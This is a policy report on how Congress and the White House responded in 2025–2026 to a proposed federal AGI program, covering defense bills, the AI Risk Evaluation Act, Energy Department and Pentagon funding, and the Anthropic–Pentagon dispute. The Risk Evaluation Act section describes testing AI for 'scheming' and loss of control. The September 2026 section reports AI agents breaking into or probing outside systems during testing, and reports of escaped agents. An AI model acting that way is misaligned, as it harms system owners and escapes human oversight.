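Several people tried to use the NDAA for fiscal year 2027 to add to section 1535. In March 2026, With Honor (2026), an organization that supports military veterans in Congress, listed two AGI proposals among its submissions for the Senate's bill. One would have added China's progress toward AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military. The other would have added threats from AGI to the duties of the department's chief AI officer. In the House, Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, filed an amendment to create a Pentagon unit that would track China's progress toward AGI (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*).

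All three proposals addressed Kuiken's worry about a Chinese surprise, but they would have improved the warning of one, whereas he had wanted to start building AGI without waiting for a warning.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of the bill it approved includes neither of With Honor's ideas. It lists an extension of the China military report to 2032 but doesn't mention AGI as a topic for the report, and its AI section has no counterpart to the steering committee. The senators concentrated on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. They wanted the Pentagon to deploy agents widely and write security standards for them. They also wanted to put the department's process for reviewing autonomous weapons into law. A summary can leave out small provisions, so the full text could still mention AGI.

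The same summary includes one item related to the physical side of the commission's plan, a requirement that the Pentagon draw up a strategy for private data centers on military bases. The government would offer land, and perhaps easier access to electricity, to companies that would own what they built there. This could speed up AI development and benefit an AGI company, but the government would not buy AGI or give the company priority over other customers for chips or transformers.

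Other members were more concerned with AI's risks. An amendment that Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, filed for a House Rules Committee vote would have ordered a review of catastrophic risks from the Pentagon's use of advanced AI. The House Armed Services Committee's draft included a section to create a program for reporting and fixing AI failures. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a separate bill in June, *To provide for secure and accountable use of artificial intelligence* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Banks, who had asked for the briefing on the steering committee, joined Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, on an amendment that the Congressional Record lists under collaboration on adversarial threats and AI security risks.

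The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the bill by 44 votes to 12 on June 4, MeriTalk reported. By mid-October the full House had passed it, but the Senate's version had not gone beyond committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers still had to agree on one text. Negotiators can add or remove provisions at that stage, and they dropped both BIOSECURE and the outbound investment rules from earlier defense bills, so the final law may differ from the October texts.

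### The Risk Evaluation Act

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) contains the most drastic language about government control of AI found in the legislative record. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the bill on September 29, 2025.

The bill would create a testing program in the Energy Department within 90 days of becoming law. The program would cover any AI system trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers would have to take part, and to hand over their code, training data and model weights if the energy secretary asked. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy.) A company that released a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The department would run classified tests for several dangers, including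 loss of human control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, and "scheming", where a system deceives its operators about its abilities or goals. Beall had asked Congress for something very similar three months earlier.

The department would also have to prepare options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. Nationalization would go further than the commission's recommendation, which had left ownership open.

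This clause has a different aim from the commission's Manhattan Project, although the two concern similar systems. The commission wanted the government to acquire AGI before China did. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted options for "preventing or managing" the development of superintelligence, and the government might nationalize a company under their clause in order to shut its project down. Their bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds people in most cognitive domains, works independently for long periods and may be able to change itself in ways that escape human control. The commission's definition of AGI required all cognitive domains, so a system that met it could well meet the bill's definition too.

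People who feared superintelligence liked the bill. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that has long argued that superintelligence could kill everyone. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) called the bill an exciting step toward preventing existential risks and found only a handful of small problems with it.

Of the four elements, the bill includes only a dedicated federal program, which would test AI that companies had already built. It would not authorize a sum of money, grant multiyear contracting authority or order a DX rating. The energy secretary could recommend more funding or a new agency in the plan due to Congress after 360 days. Nationalization, too, appears only as an option to study, and the secretary would need further authority to take over a company.

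The Energy Department might still have been better prepared for a later AGI program, since it could have demanded the weights of the most advanced American models and would have had staff who understood them. The fixed computation threshold is a weakness because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and a company could reach a dangerous level of ability while staying below it. The secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to pass a resolution before it took effect.

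The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. As of June 2026, the bill's tracking page on wtfvote.us, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), listed no later action.

### September 2026

The politics of AI changed abruptly in late summer 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that companies disclosed in September that their AI agents had broken into or probed outside systems, including US government websites, during testing. The same month, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models.

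Some members of Congress tried to fast-track two AI safety bills, but Republican senators blocked both attempts. Senators usually fast-track a bill by asking for unanimous consent, which skips most of the normal procedure but fails if a single senator objects. A blocked request therefore doesn't show how many senators opposed the bill, and its sponsors can still try the slower route through committee. Lau and colleagues present the two failures as part of a wider stall in binding safeguards, when the White House was relying on voluntary promises from AI companies.

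Less than two years after the commission urged a race to AGI, the Senate was instead considering these bills to restrain the companies in that race. The senators who blocked the bills kept AI development in private hands without voting for a federal AGI program.

### "Build the American Alternative"

On November 20, 2026, two days after the commission's latest report, two House committees published a report on Chinese AI. Moolenaar signed it with Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the Homeland Security Committee. Its first set of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative", which sounds more like the commission's 2024 proposal than anything else Congress produced does.

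The committees wanted an alternative to Chinese open-weight models, which can be freely downloaded. They had started investigating in April, and the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the announcement accompanying their report, says they also examined whether American policy left businesses to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind the Cursor coding tool, had used Chinese models for work such as customer service and programming. The report's second finding, in the House Homeland Security Committee's copy, is that the United States had no open-weight competitor at the price and performance the market demanded.

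An American competitor to those Chinese models would have to be cheap, easy to adapt and good enough for a delivery company's help desk, but it would not have to be AGI. This goal is much closer to Luong's staff paper for the commission than to the 2024 proposal. Even if a program to acquire the world's most powerful AI succeeded, DoorDash could still have a reason to download a Chinese model.

The chairmen did think the race at the frontier was getting closer. In September, an American developer had reported that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Moolenaar and Garbarino concluded that nobody could still assume a safe six-month American lead in cybersecurity. The commission's 2024 report had quoted a much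 longer American lead in AI models. The news could have revived the call for a crash program, but the chairmen mostly blamed Chinese companies for copying American systems. They said America was already racing to build superintelligence, with billions of dollars in investment.

The report's contents page gives a sense of its priorities. The recommendations run to about twelve pages, with about five on sharing information about threats and strengthening defenses, and roughly one on the American alternative. The rest cover finding out where Chinese models are in use, punishing those who copy American models illicitly, and setting rules with allies. The report also has a classified annex, as the commission's 2025 report did.

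A committee report cannot authorize or fund anything. The chairmen also urged the president to back low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Legislation on the subject was already advancing. In early September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described a bill to promote the adoption of open-source models that American companies had built, which is easier than deciding to build one, and to publicize the risks of Chinese models.

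### Why study and restriction went furthest

Congress passed laws in two of these areas, study and restriction. A steering committee costs almost nothing, and the Armed Services committees could create one without another committee's permission because all the steering committee's members work for the Pentagon. Both supporters of an AGI race and people who feared AGI could vote for it, since it has to consider how to adopt the technology and how to keep humans in charge of it. Restrictions on Chinese products had a helpful precedent. Moolenaar and Garbarino recalled that, after years of warnings, Congress eventually funded a $5 billion program to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American networks. Banning a product early is cheaper than removing it later, and the company that loses the sale is foreign.

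Regulating American developers was harder, because regulation would burden those companies and many Republicans thought it would help China. At the June 2025 hearing, Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, told Clark that safety and speed seemed to be in conflict. Clark disagreed, comparing safety features in AI to the airbags that help sell cars. By autumn 2026, some of the companies were asking to slow down, but the Senate still had not passed the two bills.

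Congress had no comparable fight over building AGI, because no voting member seems to have proposed it. Members who talked about a race generally assumed that companies would run it, and looked for ways to help them, such as more electricity, or to hold China back, such as tracking devices in chips. A sponsor of the commission's plan would have had to explain what a federal program would add to these efforts and find the money for it. The Pentagon steering committee's report on resource needs, due at the end of January 2027, may provide part of an answer.

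## The money Congress provided and the money companies spent

An AGI program could have received money without a bill of its own. Congress often gives an agency a lump sum and lets officials divide it under existing law, so the lack of a specific authorization doesn't prove that no such program was funded.

A search of public budget documents for fiscal years 2025 to 2027, as of early December 2026, found no budget line for acquiring AGI. The search covered the Energy Department's requests, congressional documents on the energy spending bills, and the summary of the Senate's latest defense draft. It did not include a line-by-line review of the Pentagon's budget books, so it could have missed a small research project there, and it could not have found a classified project.

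AI budget figures are easy to misread because they refer to different stages of spending. A president requests money, Congress appropriates it, and an agency obligates it by signing a contract or grant that it must pay. News reports also quote contract ceilings, which are the most an agency could spend, and "commitments", which may be little more than promises.

### AI money at the Energy Department

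The appropriation whose wording comes closest to AGI is a section of the July 2025 tax and spending law. Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million, available until September 30, 2026, to prepare the national laboratories' scientific data for use in AI and to begin "seed efforts" for "self-improving" AI models. Congress wanted these models for science and engineering, and a model could be very good at both without matching people at everything else, though some researchers expect AGI to come from systems that improve themselves. The sum was also small for that law, which by the department's count provided $5.4 billion across four areas of its work. The law provided another $115 million for AI in nuclear security, including weapons work.

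The Genesis Mission, the department's program for AI in science, began with an executive order in November 2025. An order can't supply money, so officials started with funds they already had. In December they announced $320 million for projects including an American Science Cloud and a Transformational AI Models Consortium, according to FedScoop. Both names resemble wording in the July law, so some of the $320 million probably came from it. The department later invited research teams to compete for at least $293 million more.

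Congress passed the department's regular appropriation for fiscal 2026 in January, two months after the order. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) shows $8.25 billion for the Office of Science in fiscal 2026 and nothing for a separate AI office. The department's nuclear security agency received $866 million for the advanced computing it uses to simulate nuclear weapons, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee.

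The administration made its first large request for Genesis in April 2026, seeking $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum to oversee the program. *Energy and Water Development* (2026), a report from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, explains that the administration wanted to take this money, along with $3.5 billion for power plants, from unspent balances of the 2021 infrastructure law. The House Appropriations Committee left both transfers out of its bill. Because it dropped them together, it may have objected more to the source of the money than to AI.

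The rest of the request gave members another reason to resist. According to the House Science Committee's figures, the administration wanted to cut the Office of Science by $1.1 billion, almost as much as the new AI office would receive. Biological and environmental research would have lost more than half its budget. The Office of Science runs ten of the national laboratories, and Genesis depends on their computers and data. House appropriators proposed about $8.5 billion for the Office of Science, more than it had received the year before. *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (Villafranca, 2026) reports that the House Appropriations Committee said its bill increased support for AI, including Genesis, but also asked for more detail on the program's costs and infrastructure needs.

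The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own draft on November 12. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the draft would cap Genesis work at about $467.8 million across three Energy Department offices, or 39 percent of what the White House had requested for the new office. Neither chamber's figure was law by early December. The department was running on a stopgap, cleared by Congress on September 1, that held spending at the previous year's level until December 11 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*).

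Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and the director of Genesis, told Wilkinson that a lack of money was keeping the program from having the impact it should. Most program directors would say the same to a reporter while Congress was deciding their budget, but appropriators in both chambers had just turned down the money the administration had requested.

In July 2026, federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to Genesis across 278 projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). Congress has not appropriated $5 billion for Genesis, so the roughly 15 agencies involved are presumably counting research they will pay for from their own budgets, and they might have funded some of it anyway. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing power, access to their models and other help.

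### The Pentagon's contracts with AI companies

In 2025 the Defense Department made agreements directly with four companies trying to build AGI. It signed one with OpenAI in June and announced similar ones with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Each had a ceiling of $200 million, for a total of $800 million. But according to the department's contract notice for OpenAI, officials obligated just under $2 million at signing, about 1 percent of the ceiling, for prototype AI tools that OpenAI was to deliver by July 2026. They could obligate more as the work progressed.

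Michael Kuiken had said that the commission's program would need "contract vehicles with AI companies", and these agreements fit that description. But he wanted the contracts to get the country to AGI, while the Pentagon was paying for military and office uses of models that the companies had already developed with their own money and would keep.

The July 2025 law also contained defense money for AI, including $250 million for "the advancement of the artificial intelligence ecosystem" and the same amount for AI at Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations on computer networks. The first item is worded vaguely enough that officials could have used it to start a small AGI project, but nothing in the documents searched suggests that they did.

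Congress was meanwhile making long-term commitments to other suppliers. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the draft bill released in November 2026, includes $40.6 billion for new multiyear contracts to buy nine kinds of munitions, among them Patriot interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. The commission wanted the same kind of authority for AI, cloud and data center companies. Tomahawks are easier to buy this way because the Navy knows what one does, roughly what it costs and how many it wants, whereas an official drafting a five-year contract for AGI would have had to guess.

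### A Manhattan Project at today's scale

The commission never said how much its program should cost, but the Manhattan Project, its model, offers a benchmark. In 2009 the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* put the cost of the bomb at $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946. That was $22 billion in 2008 dollars and would be somewhat over $30 billion at 2026 prices. The project cost about fifteen times the first estimate of about $148 million, which is a reason to be cautious about the first budget of any similar program.

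The total understates the effort, since the economy was so much smaller in the 1940s. In its peak year the project took 0.4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. American GDP was running at about $31 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2025, and allowing for growth and inflation since then, $33 trillion is a reasonable estimate for late 2026. The calculation is then:

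0.004 × $33 trillion = $132 billion a year

The 0.4 percent is a rounded figure, so the true equivalent could be anywhere from about $115 billion to $150 billion.

Scaling by share of federal spending gives a lower figure. The project took 1 percent of federal spending in its peak year, and 1 percent of today's spending is about $70 billion. This is lower than the figure based on GDP because the wartime government spent around 40 percent of GDP, while today's spends less than a quarter. (The service's notes give 1946 as the peak year, but its percentages fit 1945 better, since federal spending fell steeply once the war ended.) The comparison below uses the share of GDP because it better measures what the country gave up to build the bomb.

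Major American technology companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). The service cited a projection that AI-related investment in the United States would reach close to $600 billion in 2026.

| Money | Amount | Stage | Compared with $132 billion |
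|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department's AI models for science, July 2025 law | $150 million | Appropriated | 0.1% |
| Genesis Mission, Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | $467.8 million | Proposed cap | 0.4% |
| Pentagon agreements with four AI companies | $800 million | Combined ceiling | 0.6% |
| Energy Department's AI and quantum office, fiscal 2027 | $1.2 billion | Requested | 0.9% |
| Agencies' pledges to Genesis | Over $5 billion | Committed, over an unstated period | About 4% |
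| AI-related investment in the United States, 2026 | Close to $600 billion | Projected, mostly private | About 450% |

The federal rows overlap and cover different periods, so they can't be added up. But even a generous estimate of the total would be a small fraction of the benchmark, while companies were on course to spend more than four times the benchmark in a single year.

The secretary of war discouraged members of Congress from asking about the Manhattan Project, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave his department what the 2009 comparison calls a "blank check" for it. A secret AGI program could exist today, but probably not at the Manhattan Project's share of the economy. The government publishes its total intelligence spending, which has recently been a little over $100 billion a year, so a $132 billion program would not fit inside it. Such a program would also have to buy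 so many chips and so much electrical equipment that suppliers and their investors would notice. A program costing a billion or two would be much easier to hide.

### What the companies' money buys

The $600 billion pays for more than AGI, so it is not equivalent to four and a half Manhattan Projects. General Groves spent his money on one product for one customer, while the companies are building data centers that they also use to run chatbots, write software and rent computing power to other businesses. A data center can be used for training one month and serving customers the next, so even the companies might struggle to say how much of their spending is for AGI.

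Rival companies also duplicate one another's work. Each leading developer trains its own models and keeps its best methods secret, so money split among four companies doesn't go as far toward a single goal as it would in one project. Groves paid for some duplication too, since he backed both uranium and plutonium in case one failed. The government also has to buy access to the results like any other customer, and the seller can refuse its terms.

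Private money may also be less dependable. The Congressional Research Service's paper on AI investment compares the boom with the railway mania of the 1840s and the dot-com years, when investors put in too much and then pulled out. If investors pulled out again, the companies might have to stop building, whatever China was doing. But public money is not necessarily steadier. The 2009 comparison found that federal spending on the bomb, the moon landings and the energy research of the 1970s rose and fell quickly. In 1980 Congress set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large energy projects that private industry considered too risky, and the program ended in 1986 after oil prices dropped.

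### What Epoch AI thought a national project could build

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (July 2025) of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated that a project on this scale could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 calculations by the end of 2027. This would be about 500 times larger than the biggest run known at the time, which had produced xAI's Grok 3.

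They reached the figure in two ways. The first assumed a budget of $244 billion a year for three years. That is 0.8 percent of GDP, the share that all of NASA received at the height of the Apollo program and twice the Manhattan Project's peak share. They assumed that 80 percent would go on hardware and that each dollar would buy 30 percent more computing power every year. The chips would then run for 100 days at 40 percent of their capacity, using a faster and less precise kind of arithmetic. This gave 1.2 × 10^29 calculations. With the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, the same method gives about 6 × 10^28, still roughly 150 times as many as Grok 3's training used.

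For the second estimate, Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's sales of AI chips in the United States and assumed that the government would combine most of the resulting computing power in one project. That project would have the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips, enough for 3 × 10^29 calculations. Their headline number lies between the two estimates.

Berg and Ho also checked whether there would be enough electricity. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Companies were already planning to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and Berg and Ho thought the government could use the Defense Production Act to direct power to the project by putting the project's orders first. The commission had asked for the DX rating for much the same purpose.

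Berg and Ho assumed ample money and political support and looked mainly at physical limits. They did not predict that a national project would happen. They warned that a war over Taiwan, one of the events that might lead to such a project, could cut off the project's supply of chips. Very large training runs also need a series of smaller trials first, which extra money can't speed up by much.

In 2025 the companies spent $420 billion, well above the $244 billion a year that Berg and Ho budgeted in their first calculation, although the $420 billion covered more than training hardware. But the forecast also depended on pooling. Berg and Ho calculated that combining the computing power already spread among American companies would give the largest project four to five times as much as it had. No company can make its rivals pool their computing power, and the government has not done so. Their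 estimate for the end of 2027 therefore can't be tested unless somebody starts such a project first.

This is a problem for the commission's plan as well as for the forecast. Funding, multiyear contracts and a DX rating would have helped a federal project buy more computers, but they would not have required Google and OpenAI to pool theirs. By 2026, a government that wanted to go much further than the companies would have needed power over what they already owned.

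### Proposals for federal stakes

In 2026 politicians began to discuss public part-ownership of AI companies, though mostly as a way to share the wealth that AI might create. The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, a Senate bill, would require certain AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their equity to a public fund run by a seven-member commission. As the fund grew in value, it would pay money directly to the public. The government would also get voting rights and seats on the companies' boards.

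If the bill passed, the government would own a large share of whatever these companies built, including AGI. That would be closer to "acquiring" AGI than anything in the budget, and Congress would not have to appropriate money to buy the shares. But the bill has a different purpose. A commission responsible for paying dividends might want a company to grow steadily and avoid disasters, and not necessarily to race China. The Congressional Research Service expected that companies or their shareholders might challenge the transfer as unconstitutional.

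The idea had some support elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic had published policy proposals in favor of sharing AI's gains widely, and the service listed a public fund holding shares in AI companies as one way to do this. President Trump reportedly discussed government stakes with people in the industry, but the White House had released no details as of July 2026.

Trump's administration had already taken stakes in other technology companies. The largest was an $8.9 billion investment in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, which officials funded with money Congress had already provided for the semiconductor industry. An administration can therefore become a major shareholder without a new appropriation from Congress if an existing one covers the investment. The Commerce Department later announced letters of intent, which come before a final agreement, to invest $2 billion in nine quantum computing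 companies and $874 million in seven semiconductor companies. The Intel investment alone was larger than the total that federal agencies had committed to Genesis.

Other governments have invested directly in AI companies. Britain launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to support its own AI start-ups and rely less on foreign ones. In China, government-backed funds have invested in the industry for more than a decade, often in return for some say over a company's decisions. Among Chinese AI companies with both government and private venture capital, 71 percent received the government's money first, according to a study cited by the Congressional Research Service. A U.S. federal stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would come after private investors had put in billions.

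## What the White House said and ordered

Trump could act without Congress to create a program by executive order, as he did with the Genesis Mission, or to have his defense secretary assign a DX rating. The administration's choices on those two elements are therefore better evidence of what it wanted than anything Congress did.

Officials in these two years often called AI a race, and some compared it to the Manhattan Project. Such language doesn't commit the government to anything, so we judge each step by whether the government also committed money, legal powers or an organization.

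### January 2025

Trump took office two months after the commission reported, and on his first day he revoked President Biden's main order on AI. That order had used the Defense Production Act only to collect information. Companies training models with more than 10^26 calculations had to report their training runs, their protection of model weights and their safety test results to the Commerce Department. An administration planning to acquire AGI would have had a reason to keep this rule, since it helped officials see which American companies were furthest ahead.

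On January 21, Trump hosted Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank as they announced Stargate. The partners said they would start spending $100 billion on American data centers immediately and invest up to $500 billion over four years, beginning in Abilene, Texas. Elon Musk, who was working for Trump at the time, said publicly that they didn't have the money. The plan was closer in scale to a Manhattan Project than anything in the federal budget, and OpenAI said in its announcement that the partners hoped to build AGI. But the government would not fund or own the data centers.

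Trump promised emergency declarations to help the partners get electricity. He had declared a national energy emergency the day before and asked agencies to recommend uses of the Defense Production Act if they needed it to raise energy production. The energy declaration addressed the same kind of shortage as a DX rating would, but speeding up permits doesn't give anyone's transformer order priority. Stargate included none of the four elements.

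Two days later Trump signed an order on American leadership in AI. The order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). It gave his science adviser, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and his national security adviser 180 days to write a plan. Its definition of AI, taken from an existing law, covers almost any software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. A country could dominate AI in that sense by selling the most chips and cloud services. The commission had asked for a particular kind of system that nobody had built yet, and the order set up no program to build it.

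### "Manhattan Project 2"

In February 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" during a visit to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026). Gibbons cites the remark and the commission's recommendation as examples of how common nuclear comparisons had become. Wright may have made the comparison independently of the commission, since his department descends from the wartime project and he was speaking in a town that General Groves had built to separate uranium.

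He used the comparison again in April, when the Energy Department listed 16 of its sites where companies might build data centers. "The global race for AI dominance is the next Manhattan Project," he said in the announcement. In July the department chose four of them: Oak Ridge, the Idaho National Laboratory, and nuclear sites at Paducah, Kentucky, and Savannah River, South Carolina. This time the phrase came with a real commitment, because federal land with good access to power is worth a lot to data center developers. But the developers would pay for and own what they built, unlike the wartime plants at Oak Ridge, which the government paid for and owned.

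Wright's remarks were not a reply to the commission, and neither the January order nor the resulting plan is framed as one. Officials could have replied privately, since the commissioners were presenting their report to the administration in early 2025.

Two White House advisers disputed the premise of the proposal without naming it. In August 2025 David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that people who had predicted a sudden leap to AGI had been wrong. Several companies were releasing models of similar ability and repeatedly overtaking one another, and he thought this competition might be the best outcome available. Sriram Krishnan, who also advised on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. If they were right, a crash program would have been premature and might have weakened the competition that Sacks thought was working. But this doesn't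 fully answer Michael Kuiken, who had asked his colleagues to assume that China might spring a surprise. Steady progress among American companies is little evidence of whether China will.

Jacob Helberg, one of the proposal's three backers, was in a position to press it from inside the administration. Trump nominated him as under secretary of state for economic affairs within weeks of the commission's report, and the Senate confirmed him in October 2025. His best-known project there has been Pax Silica, an agreement he launched in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea and other partners to secure supplies of minerals, chips and other things that AI depends on. It addresses some of the same bottlenecks as the DX rating, but through diplomacy, since an under secretary of state has no laboratories and does not buy supercomputers. Cliff Sims, another backer, was still on the commission in November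 2025, so any influence he had on the administration would have come through his contacts there.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published the plan Trump had asked for, the AI Action Plan, on July 23, 2025. It recommends more than 90 actions on innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House fact sheet from June 2026, describes the plan in one line as a call to find and remove burdensome regulations. That description leaves out a few recommendations that come close to what the commission wanted.

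The plan recommended that the Pentagon make agreements with cloud providers and other owners of computing power to give the military priority access in a national emergency. The DX rating, by contrast, would have applied at once, without an emergency, and bound suppliers whether or not they had agreed to anything. The plan's agreements would also give the military computing power for a war, while the commission wanted to help AI companies get equipment for building AGI. The plan also recommended high-security data centers that the military and intelligence agencies could use. A secret AGI project would need such a data center, but so would an agency that wanted to run an ordinary chatbot on classified files.

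Trump signed three orders on AI the same day. In the order on data centers, he told officials to speed up federal permits and instructed the Commerce Department to offer financial support for large projects. This support could include loans, grants and offtake agreements, in which a buyer promises in advance to purchase what a facility will produce. An offtake agreement could serve much the same purpose as the multiyear contracts the commission had in mind, because a developer can borrow against a promised sale. The administration was at least considering two of the commission's elements, funding and long-term purchasing, but for data centers in general, and the order supplied no money.

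The other two orders had less to do with the proposal. Trump barred agencies from buying AI models that he considered ideologically biased, and set up a program to export American AI, from chips to finished models, to friendly countries. The export program was based on the assumption that the United States would gain by having as many foreign customers as possible, whereas Groves had tried to keep the bomb project secret even from most of the people working on it.

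The headline of the administration's later website on the subject, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, announces a race that "we intend to win", which is similar to the commission's language. The text below it says that whoever builds the largest "ecosystem" will set global standards and collect the economic and security rewards. On that view, the United States wins by having the most users, developers and data centers, and AGI, which the commission treated as the prize itself, would be only one way of attracting them.

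In December 2025 Trump used federal power more forcefully, but against state governments. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws he considered too burdensome. He justified this at the start of the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), by saying that leadership in AI will promote American security and "dominance across many domains". The order would leave AI companies with fewer rules to follow, and it included none of the four elements.

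### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon has normally reserved DX ratings for a small number of programs, such as nuclear missiles. Officials don't need a presidential order or a public ceremony to give one to an AI program, and a supplier could learn about it from the purchase order. Speeches and executive orders are therefore poor evidence of whether the Pentagon ever used a DX rating for AI, which remains unknown. But in February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, did threaten to use the Defense Production Act against an AI company.

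The company was Anthropic, one of the four that had signed agreements with the Pentagon the year before. Anthropic's terms did not allow the military to use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Hegseth wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he said, he might cancel the agreement, declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude on his terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused and pointed out that two of the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

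It is doubtful that the act would have given Hegseth what he wanted. A company must normally accept a rated order, but the Commerce Department's rules let it refuse if the customer won't meet its regular terms of sale or the order is for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on surveillance and weapons were regular terms, and that a Claude without them was a product it had never sold. The government could have answered that the act is broader than the rules, and that a model is the same product whatever the contract says about its use. No court had settled the point when Hegseth made the threat.

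The same uncertainty affects the commission's proposal. A DX rating is a strong tool for getting standard products sooner, such as transformers or racks of chips, and the commission wanted it mainly for such products. The rating would be a much weaker tool for getting AGI from a company that had built it and objected to the government's plans for it.

Hegseth didn't carry out the threat to invoke the act. Shortly before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase it out. After the deadline, Hegseth announced that he would declare the company a supply chain risk. American officials had mostly worried about such risks from foreign suppliers. That same night, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide its models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

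Anthropic sued in two courts in March because Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws that Congress had assigned to different courts. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled for the company at a preliminary stage and found that the government had probably punished it for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation made under the other law while it considered the case. The litigation continued into August. As filed, the lawsuits concerned whether the government could shut the company out and did not cover whether it could force the company to hand over a model.

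The dispute is still useful evidence about how far the state could compel a developer. The Pentagon and its supplier were both willing to end their relationship, even though the Pentagon was already using the supplier's model on classified networks. Neither would have had that choice if the government had owned the model. Because several companies sold similar models, Hegseth could replace one that refused, and he had less need to test his legal powers. That would change if one company got far ahead of the others, which is roughly what people expect to happen if AGI arrives suddenly. If that company refused, the government would have to choose between accepting its terms and fighting over the Defense Production Act after all.

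### Thirty days of early access

By June 2026 the White House had become worried that criminals or foreign governments would use the most capable AI models to break into American computer systems. Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the government, and certain operators of critical infrastructure, access to advanced models 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, and that Trump put off a signing planned for May amid complaints of overregulation.

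The order's policy section, in the Federal Register (2026), commits the government to "working collaboratively with the private sector". Developers could choose whether to take part. For those that took part, the National Security Agency (NSA), the federal cybersecurity agency and the Treasury were to develop a secret benchmark for deciding which models counted as frontier models, the most advanced ones, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. A developer could ask in advance whether a model still in development was likely to qualify.

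A test of this kind would have been useful to the program the commission proposed. The commissioners had defined AGI but had not said how to recognize it, and officials can't pay for a result they can't check. The NSA's benchmark had a narrower purpose, as part of a defensive program. The government would learn what a new model could do and have a month to protect its networks. It would not own the model or be able to stop its release, and the order gave developers no money to build a better one.

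### A new name and a voluntary accord

In September 2026, amid reports of escaped AI agents and calls for a slowdown, Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax". On September 19 he announced on social media that he would create an "AI Force" and appoint an AI czar. Lau and colleagues quote his promise that the administration would not "in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. He blamed Democrats for public worry about data centers and AI risk.

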